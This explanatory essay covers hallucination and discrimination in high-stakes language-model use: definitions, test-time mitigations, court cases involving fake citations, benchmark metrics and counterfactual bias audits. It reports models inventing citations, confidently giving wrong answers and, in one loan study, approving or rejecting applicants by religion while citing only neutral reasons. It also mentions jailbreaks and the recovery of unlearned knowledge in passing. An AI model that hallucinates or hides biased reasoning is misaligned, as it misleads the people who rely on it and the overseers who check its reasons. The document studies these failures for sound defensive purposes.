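# Hallucination and discrimination in high-stakes uses of language models, and the methods that reduce them after training

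## What the two failures are, and why people try to reduce them after training

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Courts, clinics, employers and lenders now use such models to summarise records, look up law, screen applicants and help decide who gets credit. These uses are high-stakes because an error can harm someone's health or deprive them of liberty, money, work or legal rights.

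Hallucination and discrimination account for much of the concern about using language models in high-stakes settings. A model hallucinates when it presents as fact a statement that is false or that its source does not support. For example, lawyers have submitted briefs citing cases that do not exist. Discrimination is worse treatment or worse outcomes for people because of a protected attribute such as race, sex, age or disability. A rejected job applicant has sued Workday, which makes hiring software, alleging such discrimination. Test-time (or inference-time) methods aim to reduce both failures without retraining the model. While the model is in use, they change its input, the numbers it computes, the words it picks or the text it has produced.

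### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, opens with a case in which factuality and faithfulness conflict. A statement is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with the source the user told the model to use, whether or not that source is right. In the example, a document names the previous holder of an office, and a user asks who holds the office today. If the model copies the name from the document, its answer is faithful but false. If it gives the newer name, which it learned in training, its answer is true but the document doesn't support it. If the user had asked who held the office *according to the document*, the old name would be correct.

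The original question also has an answer that meets both standards: the document lists this person as the officeholder as of its date, but it doesn't show who holds the office now.

An answer can be true and still be unfaithful to the text the model was given. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text states that Google was founded in 2001, but the model answers 1998, which is correct. Whether this is a problem depends on the task. A fact-checker wants the correct date, but someone summarising a witness statement for a court needs the date the witness gave, even if it is wrong.

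The word "hallucination" has drifted between these standards, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, recount. Researchers in machine translation first used it for output unrelated to the sentence they had asked the system to translate. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even a true one. Once models began answering questions with no document in front of them, it came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong. Liu and colleagues propose a definition that makes the standard explicit. Whoever judges an answer has to fix three things: a reference world, which settles what counts as true; a view, meaning the part of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy, which settles which source wins when two disagree. The judge then splits the output *y*, written in response to the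 input *x*, into separate factual claims *c*. A truth function *T*(*x*, *c*) labels each claim true, false or unknown, and

*y* hallucinates if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *y*.

The newer office-holder's name is a hallucination under the policy "the document wins", and the older name is one under "the world wins". Splitting the text into claims also matters, because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article about a company that reported revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' forecasts. A summary stating that the company beat the forecasts with revenue of $2.1 billion is right about the revenue and wrong about the forecasts.

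This definition does not count claims labelled unknown as hallucinations, but the older usage in summarisation does. The older usage is safer for a hospital discharge summary or a legal memo, because the reader assumes that the record supports every line.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and treats factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it matches the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination. The distinction matters in practice because declining to answer can prevent an invented claim, but a model with outdated knowledge needs new information,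 such as a current document, to answer correctly. Still, the distinction does not help the person who acts on the outdated answer, and deployers can seldom inspect a vendor's training data to apply it. Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that Wikipedia is in the training data of most advanced models. For high-stakes use, it makes more sense to count any confidently stated false answer as a hallucination, whatever its origin.

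The meaning of a reported improvement depends on how hallucination is defined. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% measures, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the definition also shapes what benchmarks measure. One way around this problem is to test models in artificial environments whose true state the tester knows completely. *HalluWorld* (2026) did this with a dozen frontier and open models. The frontier models made almost no errors about information directly in front of them, but they still made errors about things observed earlier and about what would follow from a chain of events.

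### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two forms of discrimination. In one, disparate treatment, the protected attribute itself changes the decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*). A screening model fits this description if it lowers a résumé's score when only the name changes, from one common among white applicants to one common among Black applicants.

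Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face gives groups unequal outcomes. The Supreme Court first accepted this theory in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* summarises. The employer required a certain level of schooling or a pass in an internal test for work in its best-paid departments. The Court held the policy unlawful because of its effect on racial minorities. Similarly, a model that marks applicants down for gaps in employment applies one rule to everybody but may reject more women, because they more often leave work to care for children.

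European law makes a similar distinction under other names. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), on equal treatment irrespective of racial or ethnic origin, is still in force. Article 2, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Concept of discrimination* (2000), bans direct discrimination, meaning less favourable treatment on grounds of origin, and indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts people of some origin at a particular disadvantage. An unequal outcome alone is not enough to establish unlawful discrimination in either system, because an employer can defend a requirement that the job really calls for.

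The two forms need different tests. To look for disparate treatment, an auditor submits pairs of inputs that are identical except for a signal of the attribute, and checks whether the decision changes. To look for disparate impact, the auditor compares outcomes across groups of real applicants. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, for instance by relying on a proxy such as the college someone attended. Correcting disparate impact can also lead to disparate treatment, as when a lender that finds unequal approval rates adjusts its decisions by race. The Mortgage Bankers Association raised this complaint when it sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law bars (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Describing a method as "less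 discriminatory" is therefore incomplete without a stated standard, as is saying that it produces "fewer hallucinations".

Fixing one failure does not fix the other. A model could state only true things about every applicant and still weigh those facts differently depending on the applicant's race.

### How a model produces text, and where one can intervene

The software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and updates the numbers, which are called activations. From the last layer's activations, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A token's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of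 the exponentials of all the scores. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of single steps. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, write it as

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

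where *x* is the input and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. No step in this loop compares a token with the world, or asks whether a difference between two applicants ought to matter. A score measures how well a token continues the text so far. Each choice also becomes part of the input for the next. If the model picks the former office-holder's name early in a sentence, the rest may be a fluent account of the wrong person, and adjusting the later words will not repair it.

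Huang identifies five places on this path where a change can still affect the result. They differ in how much access to the model they require, and for many deployers this determines which one they use.

| Place | What changes | Access usually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Instructions, worked examples, retrieved documents | A text interface |
| Activations | The numbers at chosen layers | Open weights, so that software can read and edit the numbers |
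| Token scores | The ranking of candidate words | Token scores; some methods also read intermediate layers |
| Finished draft | Claims that a checker confirms, corrects or deletes | A text interface |
| Decision to answer | Whether to answer fully, partly or not at all | Often a text interface alone |

Customers of a commercial model ordinarily have only a text interface, which takes in text and returns text. With open weights, the developer has published the model's numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter its workings. Access to token scores lies in between, and sources differ on how to classify methods that edit those scores. Si and colleagues treat them as usable only on open-weight models, while *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, classes them as "black-box" methods that need no access to the model's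 internals. Both descriptions fit some cases. A vendor may expose scores without releasing weights, but a method that compares the model's early and late layers needs access to its internals. It is therefore practical to check what a vendor's interface returns before choosing a method.

The survey sorts the field into three tiers. External controls assemble the model's input, screen its input and output with separate filters called guardrails, or adjust its token scores. Internal manipulations include steering, which edits the model's activations to change its behaviour; unlearning, which suppresses chosen knowledge at run time; and pruning, which removes components of the model. Pruning is an awkward fit because engineers usually do it before the model goes into use, as the survey acknowledges for pruning against bias. The third tier, system-level orchestration, divides the work among several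 models, for instance with one proposing an answer, another challenging it and a third judging.

Research has covered this scheme unevenly. Of the 27 papers that Si and colleagues reviewed, 22 addressed unsafe output or jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. According to the survey, factuality is the least developed use of guardrails, and there is little work on how the choice of tokens affects fairness. How well a method handles harmful requests is weak evidence of how well it prevents invented citations or biased scores.

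### The case for acting after training

The simplest argument for reducing these failures after training is that retraining the model may be impossible or impractical. A clinic that rents a model through a vendor's interface cannot retrain it because it does not have the weights. A deployer with open weights could in principle retrain a model, but Si and colleagues point out that this takes good data, expensive processors and time. Adding an instruction, a document search or an output filter takes much less.

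Rules also differ by place and use, and they change over time, as American credit law did in 2026. On April 22 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* judged it unclear whether courts would agree with it. The Bureau's position, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, is that the Act does not permit tests based on effects, while the Fair Housing Act does. Many mortgage lenders therefore still face disparate-impact risk, and the change mainly affects credit cards, personal loans and similar products, according to Consumer Finance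 Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The rule does not change state laws. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 to challenge the rule.

The law on hiring is no more settled. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, no longer pursues charges that allege only disparate impact. Its new enforcement plan prioritizes disparate treatment, and Mondaq's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Releases Revised National Enforcement Plan* adds that a nonbinding Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 called the agency's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. But Title VII still prohibits both forms of discrimination and applies to AI hiring tools, according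 to National Law Review, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The law firm Epstein Becker Green lists eight states, including California, Illinois and New York, that have kept or widened liability for disparate impact. A vendor can hardly train one set of weights to suit all of these regimes, but a deployer can attach one check to mortgage decisions in New Jersey and another to credit card applications elsewhere. This is a reason to have an adjustable layer, though it doesn't establish that any particular check would satisfy a court.

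New faults also appear after release. The office-holder resigns, a drug label changes, or someone finds a phrasing that gets past a safeguard. A deployer can add a document to the search collection or a rule to the filter the same day, and can withdraw the change just as fast if it does harm. Si and colleagues also note that each intervention can carry a version number and a log entry, and some guardrails record which policy a request triggered and its risk score. A lender that must explain months later why it refused a loan may find such a record as valuable as the correction.

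A more ambitious argument is that training could never be enough. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents a proof from *Hallucination is Inevitable*. In the proof, each model is a computable function from questions to answers, and *f* gives the one correct answer to every question. If we list the models, at every stage of their training, as *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, … and the questions as *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, …, we can define *f* so that *f*(*s*₁) differs from *h*₁(*s*₁), *f*(*s*₂) from *h*₂(*s*₂), and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. Cossio infers that models need outside safeguards and human oversight.

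The advice is sound, but the theorem gives it little support. The proof constructs *f* to make the listed models fail, so it doesn't show how often a model errs on leases or drug doses. Declining to answer also counts as an error under the theorem, although it may be the right thing to do in a clinic. And a model combined with an automatic filter is still a computable function, so the theorem applies to the combined system too. The better reason for outside safeguards is that some of them bring in information the model lacks, such as a current register or an expert's judgment.

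*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined the interpretation of residential leases under New South Wales law. It scored legal correctness, the integrity of the evidence and the safety of the decision separately, and strength on one measure could not make up for a serious fault on another. Accuracy was a poor guide to the broader scores. Serious failures fell sharply as the researchers added safeguards one after another. The study covers one narrow area of law, and because the safeguards accumulated, the results show less about what each would do alone.

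### The objection, and how far the reply meets it

Critics can object that test-time methods leave the model's weights unchanged. If training has tied certain names to certain jobs, telling the model to be fair removes the visible symptom on the inputs that were tested, but the association is still in the weights. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* provides much of the evidence for this objection. Small changes of wording can undo an instruction, and attackers adapt to fixed filters. Adversarial probing has recovered knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have removed, and strong steering can push activations outside the range in which the model works properly. The survey adds that no external control formally guarantees safety by itself.

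A patch may also make something else worse. Si and colleagues applied eight methods to four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Changes to the input tended to reduce unsafe behaviour, but could worsen truthfulness and bias and lead the model to refuse harmless requests. Internal changes did better on truthfulness and bias, but often made the model less useful in general. Changes to the output brought modest gains with few side effects. A method can also work as intended but target the wrong standard. Huang observes that making a model rely more on a supplied passage can increase both faithfulness to the passage and factual error in the same answer. Given the outdated document about the office-holder, such a method makes the false name more likely.

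Another concern is that vendors have less reason to fix the model if deployers can always add another filter. People may also mistake a neat log of interventions for proof that the system is safe.

The survey responds that training and test-time control complement each other. Training establishes broad, stable default behaviour, and test-time control governs how the model applies it in a particular exchange, under rules and with documents that nobody could have included in training. The survey acknowledges that test-time control cannot replace a sound model, because without one it may be "brittle, reactive, or incomplete". The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than the objection suggests, but the response does answer the charge that patching is pointless.

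It is less reassuring for someone deciding about a deployment. A deployer usually controls only the outer layer, not the vendor's training, and can use the model with safeguards, use it without them, or keep it away from the task. The objection still supports the last option, because adding several fragile checks does not make a model that is too unreliable for bail reports fit for them. The survey recommends combining methods, since none suffices alone. Yet it lists the behaviour of combined methods as an open problem, and warns that filters and decoding changes that each seem acceptable alone can together suppress legitimate answers.

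## How hallucination in deployed systems is documented

A deployer needs to know how often a model hallucinates without a safeguard to judge whether the safeguard reduces hallucination. This rate is hard to find for systems in everyday use because most false statements leave no public trace. Courts are the main exception, because lawyers file their arguments on the record, their opponents have a strong reason to check them, and judges often write about the invented cases they find.

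### Court decisions

*Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a Manhattan federal court, made the problem famous. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving hallucinated content, the plaintiff's lawyers had a limited research subscription and turned to ChatGPT for precedents. Their brief cited and quoted at least six decisions that do not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

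Castel attached one of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the decision as an illustration. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two major commercial databases of American law, added its full text with links to the cases it cited. Some of those links led to other fakes. Both companies removed the text within a few days, but until then a lawyer checking the citation in either database could have found the invented case.

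*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on the problem. Charlotin adds a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone doesn't qualify. He makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved, which he calls a judgment call. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, from January 2026, the court did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin ran the brief through his own reference checker and found at least two.

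By November 23, 2026, the database held 2,334 cases. The legal-data company Vaquill downloaded the entries on October 12, when there were 2,184, and counted 1,492 from the United States. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Many cases ended in a warning, and only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction. The database covers other countries less thoroughly because their court documents are harder to get. A barrister's separate list for the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

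The database includes only errors that were caught, so it can't show who makes the most. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms behind 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. About half of the 129 firms were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files, and a large firm has more people who might catch an error before the brief goes out, so these figures don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless.

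### Real cases, falsely described

An invented case is the easiest error to prove. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reviews court decisions about hallucinated citations and sorts the errors into five types. Their companion piece, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, explains that a database lookup can expose the first two types in the table below, while detecting the others requires access to the opinion itself.

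| Error | What is wrong | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case | A database lookup |
| Case name mismatch | The citation leads to a different case from the one named | A database lookup |
| Incorrect page reference | The cited page does not support the point | The opinion, with its official page numbers |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the opinion | The opinion's text |
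| Misrepresentation | The case does not support the claim | Someone, or something, able to read and understand the opinion |

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute about legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how hallucinated statements can survive a correction. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief on January 22, 2026. Five days later the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and hallucinated statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted using a generative AI tool to revise the text, attributed the failure to verify the text to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected version. That version removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements themselves.

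One of them concerned *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief still cited it for the idea that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in another's interest, nearly always have money at stake alongside the organisation they serve. Vice Chancellor Lori Will read the decision and found no support for that idea. In the order *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, Will (2026) notes that the decision concerns someone who used corporate funds for personal benefit. Rollo had insisted that the authorities were real and supported the argument, and had complained that the other side should have raised the matter privately first. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations to a court.

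Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger and was leading a trial of the tool, Perplexity Enterprise. The firm had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations, but Rollo filed the brief without personally verifying the authorities or rechecking the citations after that review. In a decision that Brinsa dates to November 13, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 and spared the firm because of its safeguards. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) confirms both the fine and the decision to spare the firm.

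Looking up the case would not have caught the *Perconti* error, because the case exists. Using a search tool, Perplexity, did not prevent the error either. Products that search case law before answering also make mistakes, although LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) dismisses the best-known measurements, from 2024, as outdated. Other lawyers have tried the same kind of repair. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law that rested on them. According to Vaquill, the court called this a coverup, and the penalties and fees came to more than $110,000.

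Some failures are even harder to notice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments made in earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Legal advice can be bad in these ways without containing a false statement, so it may not count as hallucination. It can still lose a case, but judges will seldom write about AI as a result.

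### Why a count of cases is not a rate

A hallucination reaches one of these lists only if it gets into a filing, someone notices it, the court writes about it, and the person keeping the list finds the decision. Cases drop out at each step, so the totals are minimums. People looking for the same decisions also find different numbers. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 889 decisions on Lexis that carried Lexis's warning about unverifiable citations and 797 on Westlaw, while Charlotin had 1,058 cases from the United States.

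The number of documented cases is a minimum, and dividing it by the number of all lawsuits gives a misleading rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or one in 41,000. But many of those lawsuits will have involved no AI, and many will have ended before anyone cited a precedent. Someone deciding whether to let a model draft briefs needs to know what fraction of AI-drafted briefs contain a false citation, which can't be calculated because nobody knows how many such briefs there are.

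The number appears to be growing quickly. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that the share filed by people without a lawyer, excluding prisoners, rose from about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, which covers the same research, reports that one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text. When use grows this fast, the number of filings with errors can rise even as each filing becomes less likely to contain one.

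The number of cases fell in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and says of the overall total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Part of the decline may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. It grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, more than the 117 listed for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must belong to earlier quarters. The most recent figures will probably rise as more decisions are found. The fall could also mean that lawyers check more carefully, or that errors have shifted toward misdescriptions that fewer people notice, but the counts alone don't show which of these explanations is right.

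A controlled test can at least partly measure how often models hallucinate citations, because the researcher knows how many citations the model produced. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The tasks asked for documents like those that had caused trouble in court. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers checked them all against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases.

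About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The figure fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model released in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These percentages sound small, but a brief contains many citations. If each one went wrong independently, the chance of at least one bad citation among 20 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰ ≈ 74%

for GPT-5.1, compared with about 22% for the mid-2024 model. Errors probably cluster in difficult documents, which would make the true chances lower. On the other hand, the newer models put more citations in each document and chose more obscure cases, which take longer to check.

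Liu, Stammbach and Henderson conclude that the problem is not correcting itself. Their results are evidence against the idea that each new model hallucinates less than the last, but don't refute Charlotin's explanation for 2026. The newest model they tested is now several generations old, they tested only free default models, and their chart of court cases is cumulative, so it could not have shown a fall. They left out misquotations and misrepresentations, so their rates are also minimums.

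Scientific papers allow a much larger audit, because anyone can check their references without waiting for a reader to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online collections and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. They were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small and early-career teams. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction. If specialist reviewers miss most invented references, busy judges and opposing lawyers probably miss many too.

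### What AA-Omniscience measures

To compare models on more than legal citations, many people use a test that the independent firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. According to the firm's *AA-Omniscience*, an AI agent wrote the test's 6,000 questions, which cover six domains, from authoritative academic and industry sources. The test covers what a model remembers from training, so it measures factuality rather than faithfulness and doesn't show whether a model will summarise a medical record accurately.

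A model can answer each question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, meaning correct answers as a share of all questions, and a hallucination rate, which covers only the questions the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined).

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A hallucination rate of 50% means that it answers 20 of the other 40 wrongly and declines to answer the remaining 20. A user gets a wrong answer to 20% of all questions, and 25% of the answers the model gives are wrong.

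Artificial Analysis also combines the results into an index from −100 to 100. For 100 questions, the index is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change it. At launch, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

The table applies this arithmetic to three real models and gives approximate counts per 100 questions. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 follow from the accuracy and hallucination rates in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test. Those for Claude Fable 5.1 follow from its accuracy and index on a 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

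| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 25% | 40 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% | about 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 26% | 43 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered equally many questions correctly, but Grok 4 more often declined when it didn't have the right answer. Claude Fable 5.1 scored within a point of the top of its leaderboard because it answered so many questions correctly. When it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. The lowest hallucination rate on that leaderboard was 1%, from a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model can easily achieve a low rate by declining to answer, and a program that refused every question would score 0%.

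In autumn 2026, hallucination rates differed widely among the leading models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, a setting that lets the model do the most reasoning before it answers. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the firm had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The effort settings don't match, so small differences would mean little, but the gap between 59% and 4% is too large to dismiss for that reason. Without each model's accuracy, though, a deployer can't tell from these rates how many false answers users will see.

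The right choice also depends on how much harm a false answer does. In the index, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Compare Claude Fable 5.1 with an imaginary cautious model that gets 40 questions right and 3 wrong and declines 57. Fable scores higher on the index, 43 to 37. If each wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the scores become 67 − 24*k* and 40 − 3*k*, and the cautious model scores higher once *k* exceeds about 1.3. For a drug dose or a filing deadline, *k* could easily be far higher.

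Scores from different dates may not be comparable either. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, which lowered most scores even though the models hadn't changed. The firm also checked whether publishing some of the questions gave models an advantage, and found that 86 models had almost the same results on the public questions as on the private ones, with a correlation of 0.991.

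### Clinics and developers' own figures

Hospitals have no close equivalent to the court record. Clinical notes are confidential, and no opposing side checks them for mistakes. If an AI-written note records that a patient denied having chest pain when nobody asked, the error may never be found, or may be found only after another doctor has relied on it.

To measure such errors, reviewers compare notes with recordings of the visits or with the original charts. They mark each statement the source does not support, even if it happens to be true, and grade how much harm it could do. They must also look for omissions. An unrecorded allergy isn't a hallucination, because the model has stated nothing false, but it can be just as dangerous.

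*AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), a secondhand summary from Yesil Science, reports that even the most advanced models often cite the wrong papers when giving medical advice. This resembles the case-name and misrepresentation errors in court, where the source exists but doesn't support the claim. Yin's audit also covered PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, so a doctor may find that a reference is invented even in a published article. Neither source gives an error rate for clinical notes, so a clinic considering an AI note-taker would need to measure one on its own visits.

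Developers publish their own test results when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. These can be the first figures available for a new model, but the developer chooses the questions, the instructions, the effort setting and whether the model can search the web. A hallucination rate measured on short factual questions with search turned on is weak evidence of how often a model will hallucinate when it summarises a patient's chart.

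Developers can also change their published figures after release. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published results and was still changing others. The report was about evaluation figures in general, not hallucination in particular, but a deployer who relies on a developer's figure should still keep a dated copy of the document that contains it and rerun the test on its own tasks.

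### What a deployer should record

Public records often lack the details needed to work out what went wrong. Of the 587 American lawyer entries that Vaquill examined, 466 had "Implied" or "Unidentified" where the name of the AI tool should be. A deployer can write these things down at the time. The questions that Will put to Rollo and the firm make a good starting point, and most of them apply equally well to a clinic or a lender. For each incident, the record should cover:

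- the model and its version, the effort setting, the product it ran in, and the date;
- who entered the prompt, the exact prompt, any documents supplied, and the full output;
- the false or unsupported statement, the source that exposes it, and the type of error (invented, misattributed, misquoted, misdescribed or out of date);
- who checked the output before use, what instructions they had, whether they opened the sources, and whether their edits reached the final version;
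- who found the error and when, where the statement had gone by then, and what harm it did;
- what the correction changed, and whether someone reread the source before making it;
- the AI policy in force at the time, and how the people involved had learned of it.

Because these files may contain patient data or privileged legal material, they need the same protection as the originals.

The deployer should also log how many times staff used the system and have someone check a random sample of outputs that nobody has complained about. The sample makes it possible to estimate the error rate, whereas incident reports count only the errors that somebody noticed. The deployer should also record the questions the system declined to answer, because a new safeguard can reduce the number of incidents just by making the system answer less often.

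## How discrimination in deployed systems is documented

Discrimination seldom shows in a single output, unlike an invented court case, which someone with access to a law library can expose from the brief alone. A rejected applicant gets a plausible reason, such as too much debt, but the letter doesn't show what the model would have written to a person of another race or religion, so someone has to compare decisions to find out.

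In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, finding that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The model didn't cite religion as a factor in either answer, and either would have looked reasonable by itself. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

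### The counterfactual-pair audit

Two inputs like these loan applications form a counterfactual pair. The method is older than language models. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, some under names common among Black Americans and others under names common among white Americans. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) use the same design in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* to test models on mortgage decisions.

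An auditor begins with base documents, such as résumés, loan files or patient notes. Real documents contain the gaps and oddities found in practice, but the auditor may need to add missing details. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs from emergency visits to a Boston hospital and invented first names because the hospital's research records contain none.

Next, the auditor changes the signal and keeps all other relevant details the same. The signal can be an explicit label ("a Black woman"), a name, a pronoun or a neighbourhood. Some auditors make many versions of each document. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested each of 100 cases in a neutral form and with 33 social descriptions. Young and Matthews changed the patient's sex and chose a new first name from the same racial group so that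 the patient's apparent race would not change. They left 22 cases unpaired, including pregnancy complaints, because the swapped version would have made no medical sense.

The auditor then submits both versions with the same instructions, preferably several times, to avoid mistaking variation between runs for bias. Models can give different answers to identical inputs even when the software always picks the most likely token. When Young and Matthews submitted 500 cases to Gemini 3 Flash twice with that setting, 0.4% of the answers changed.

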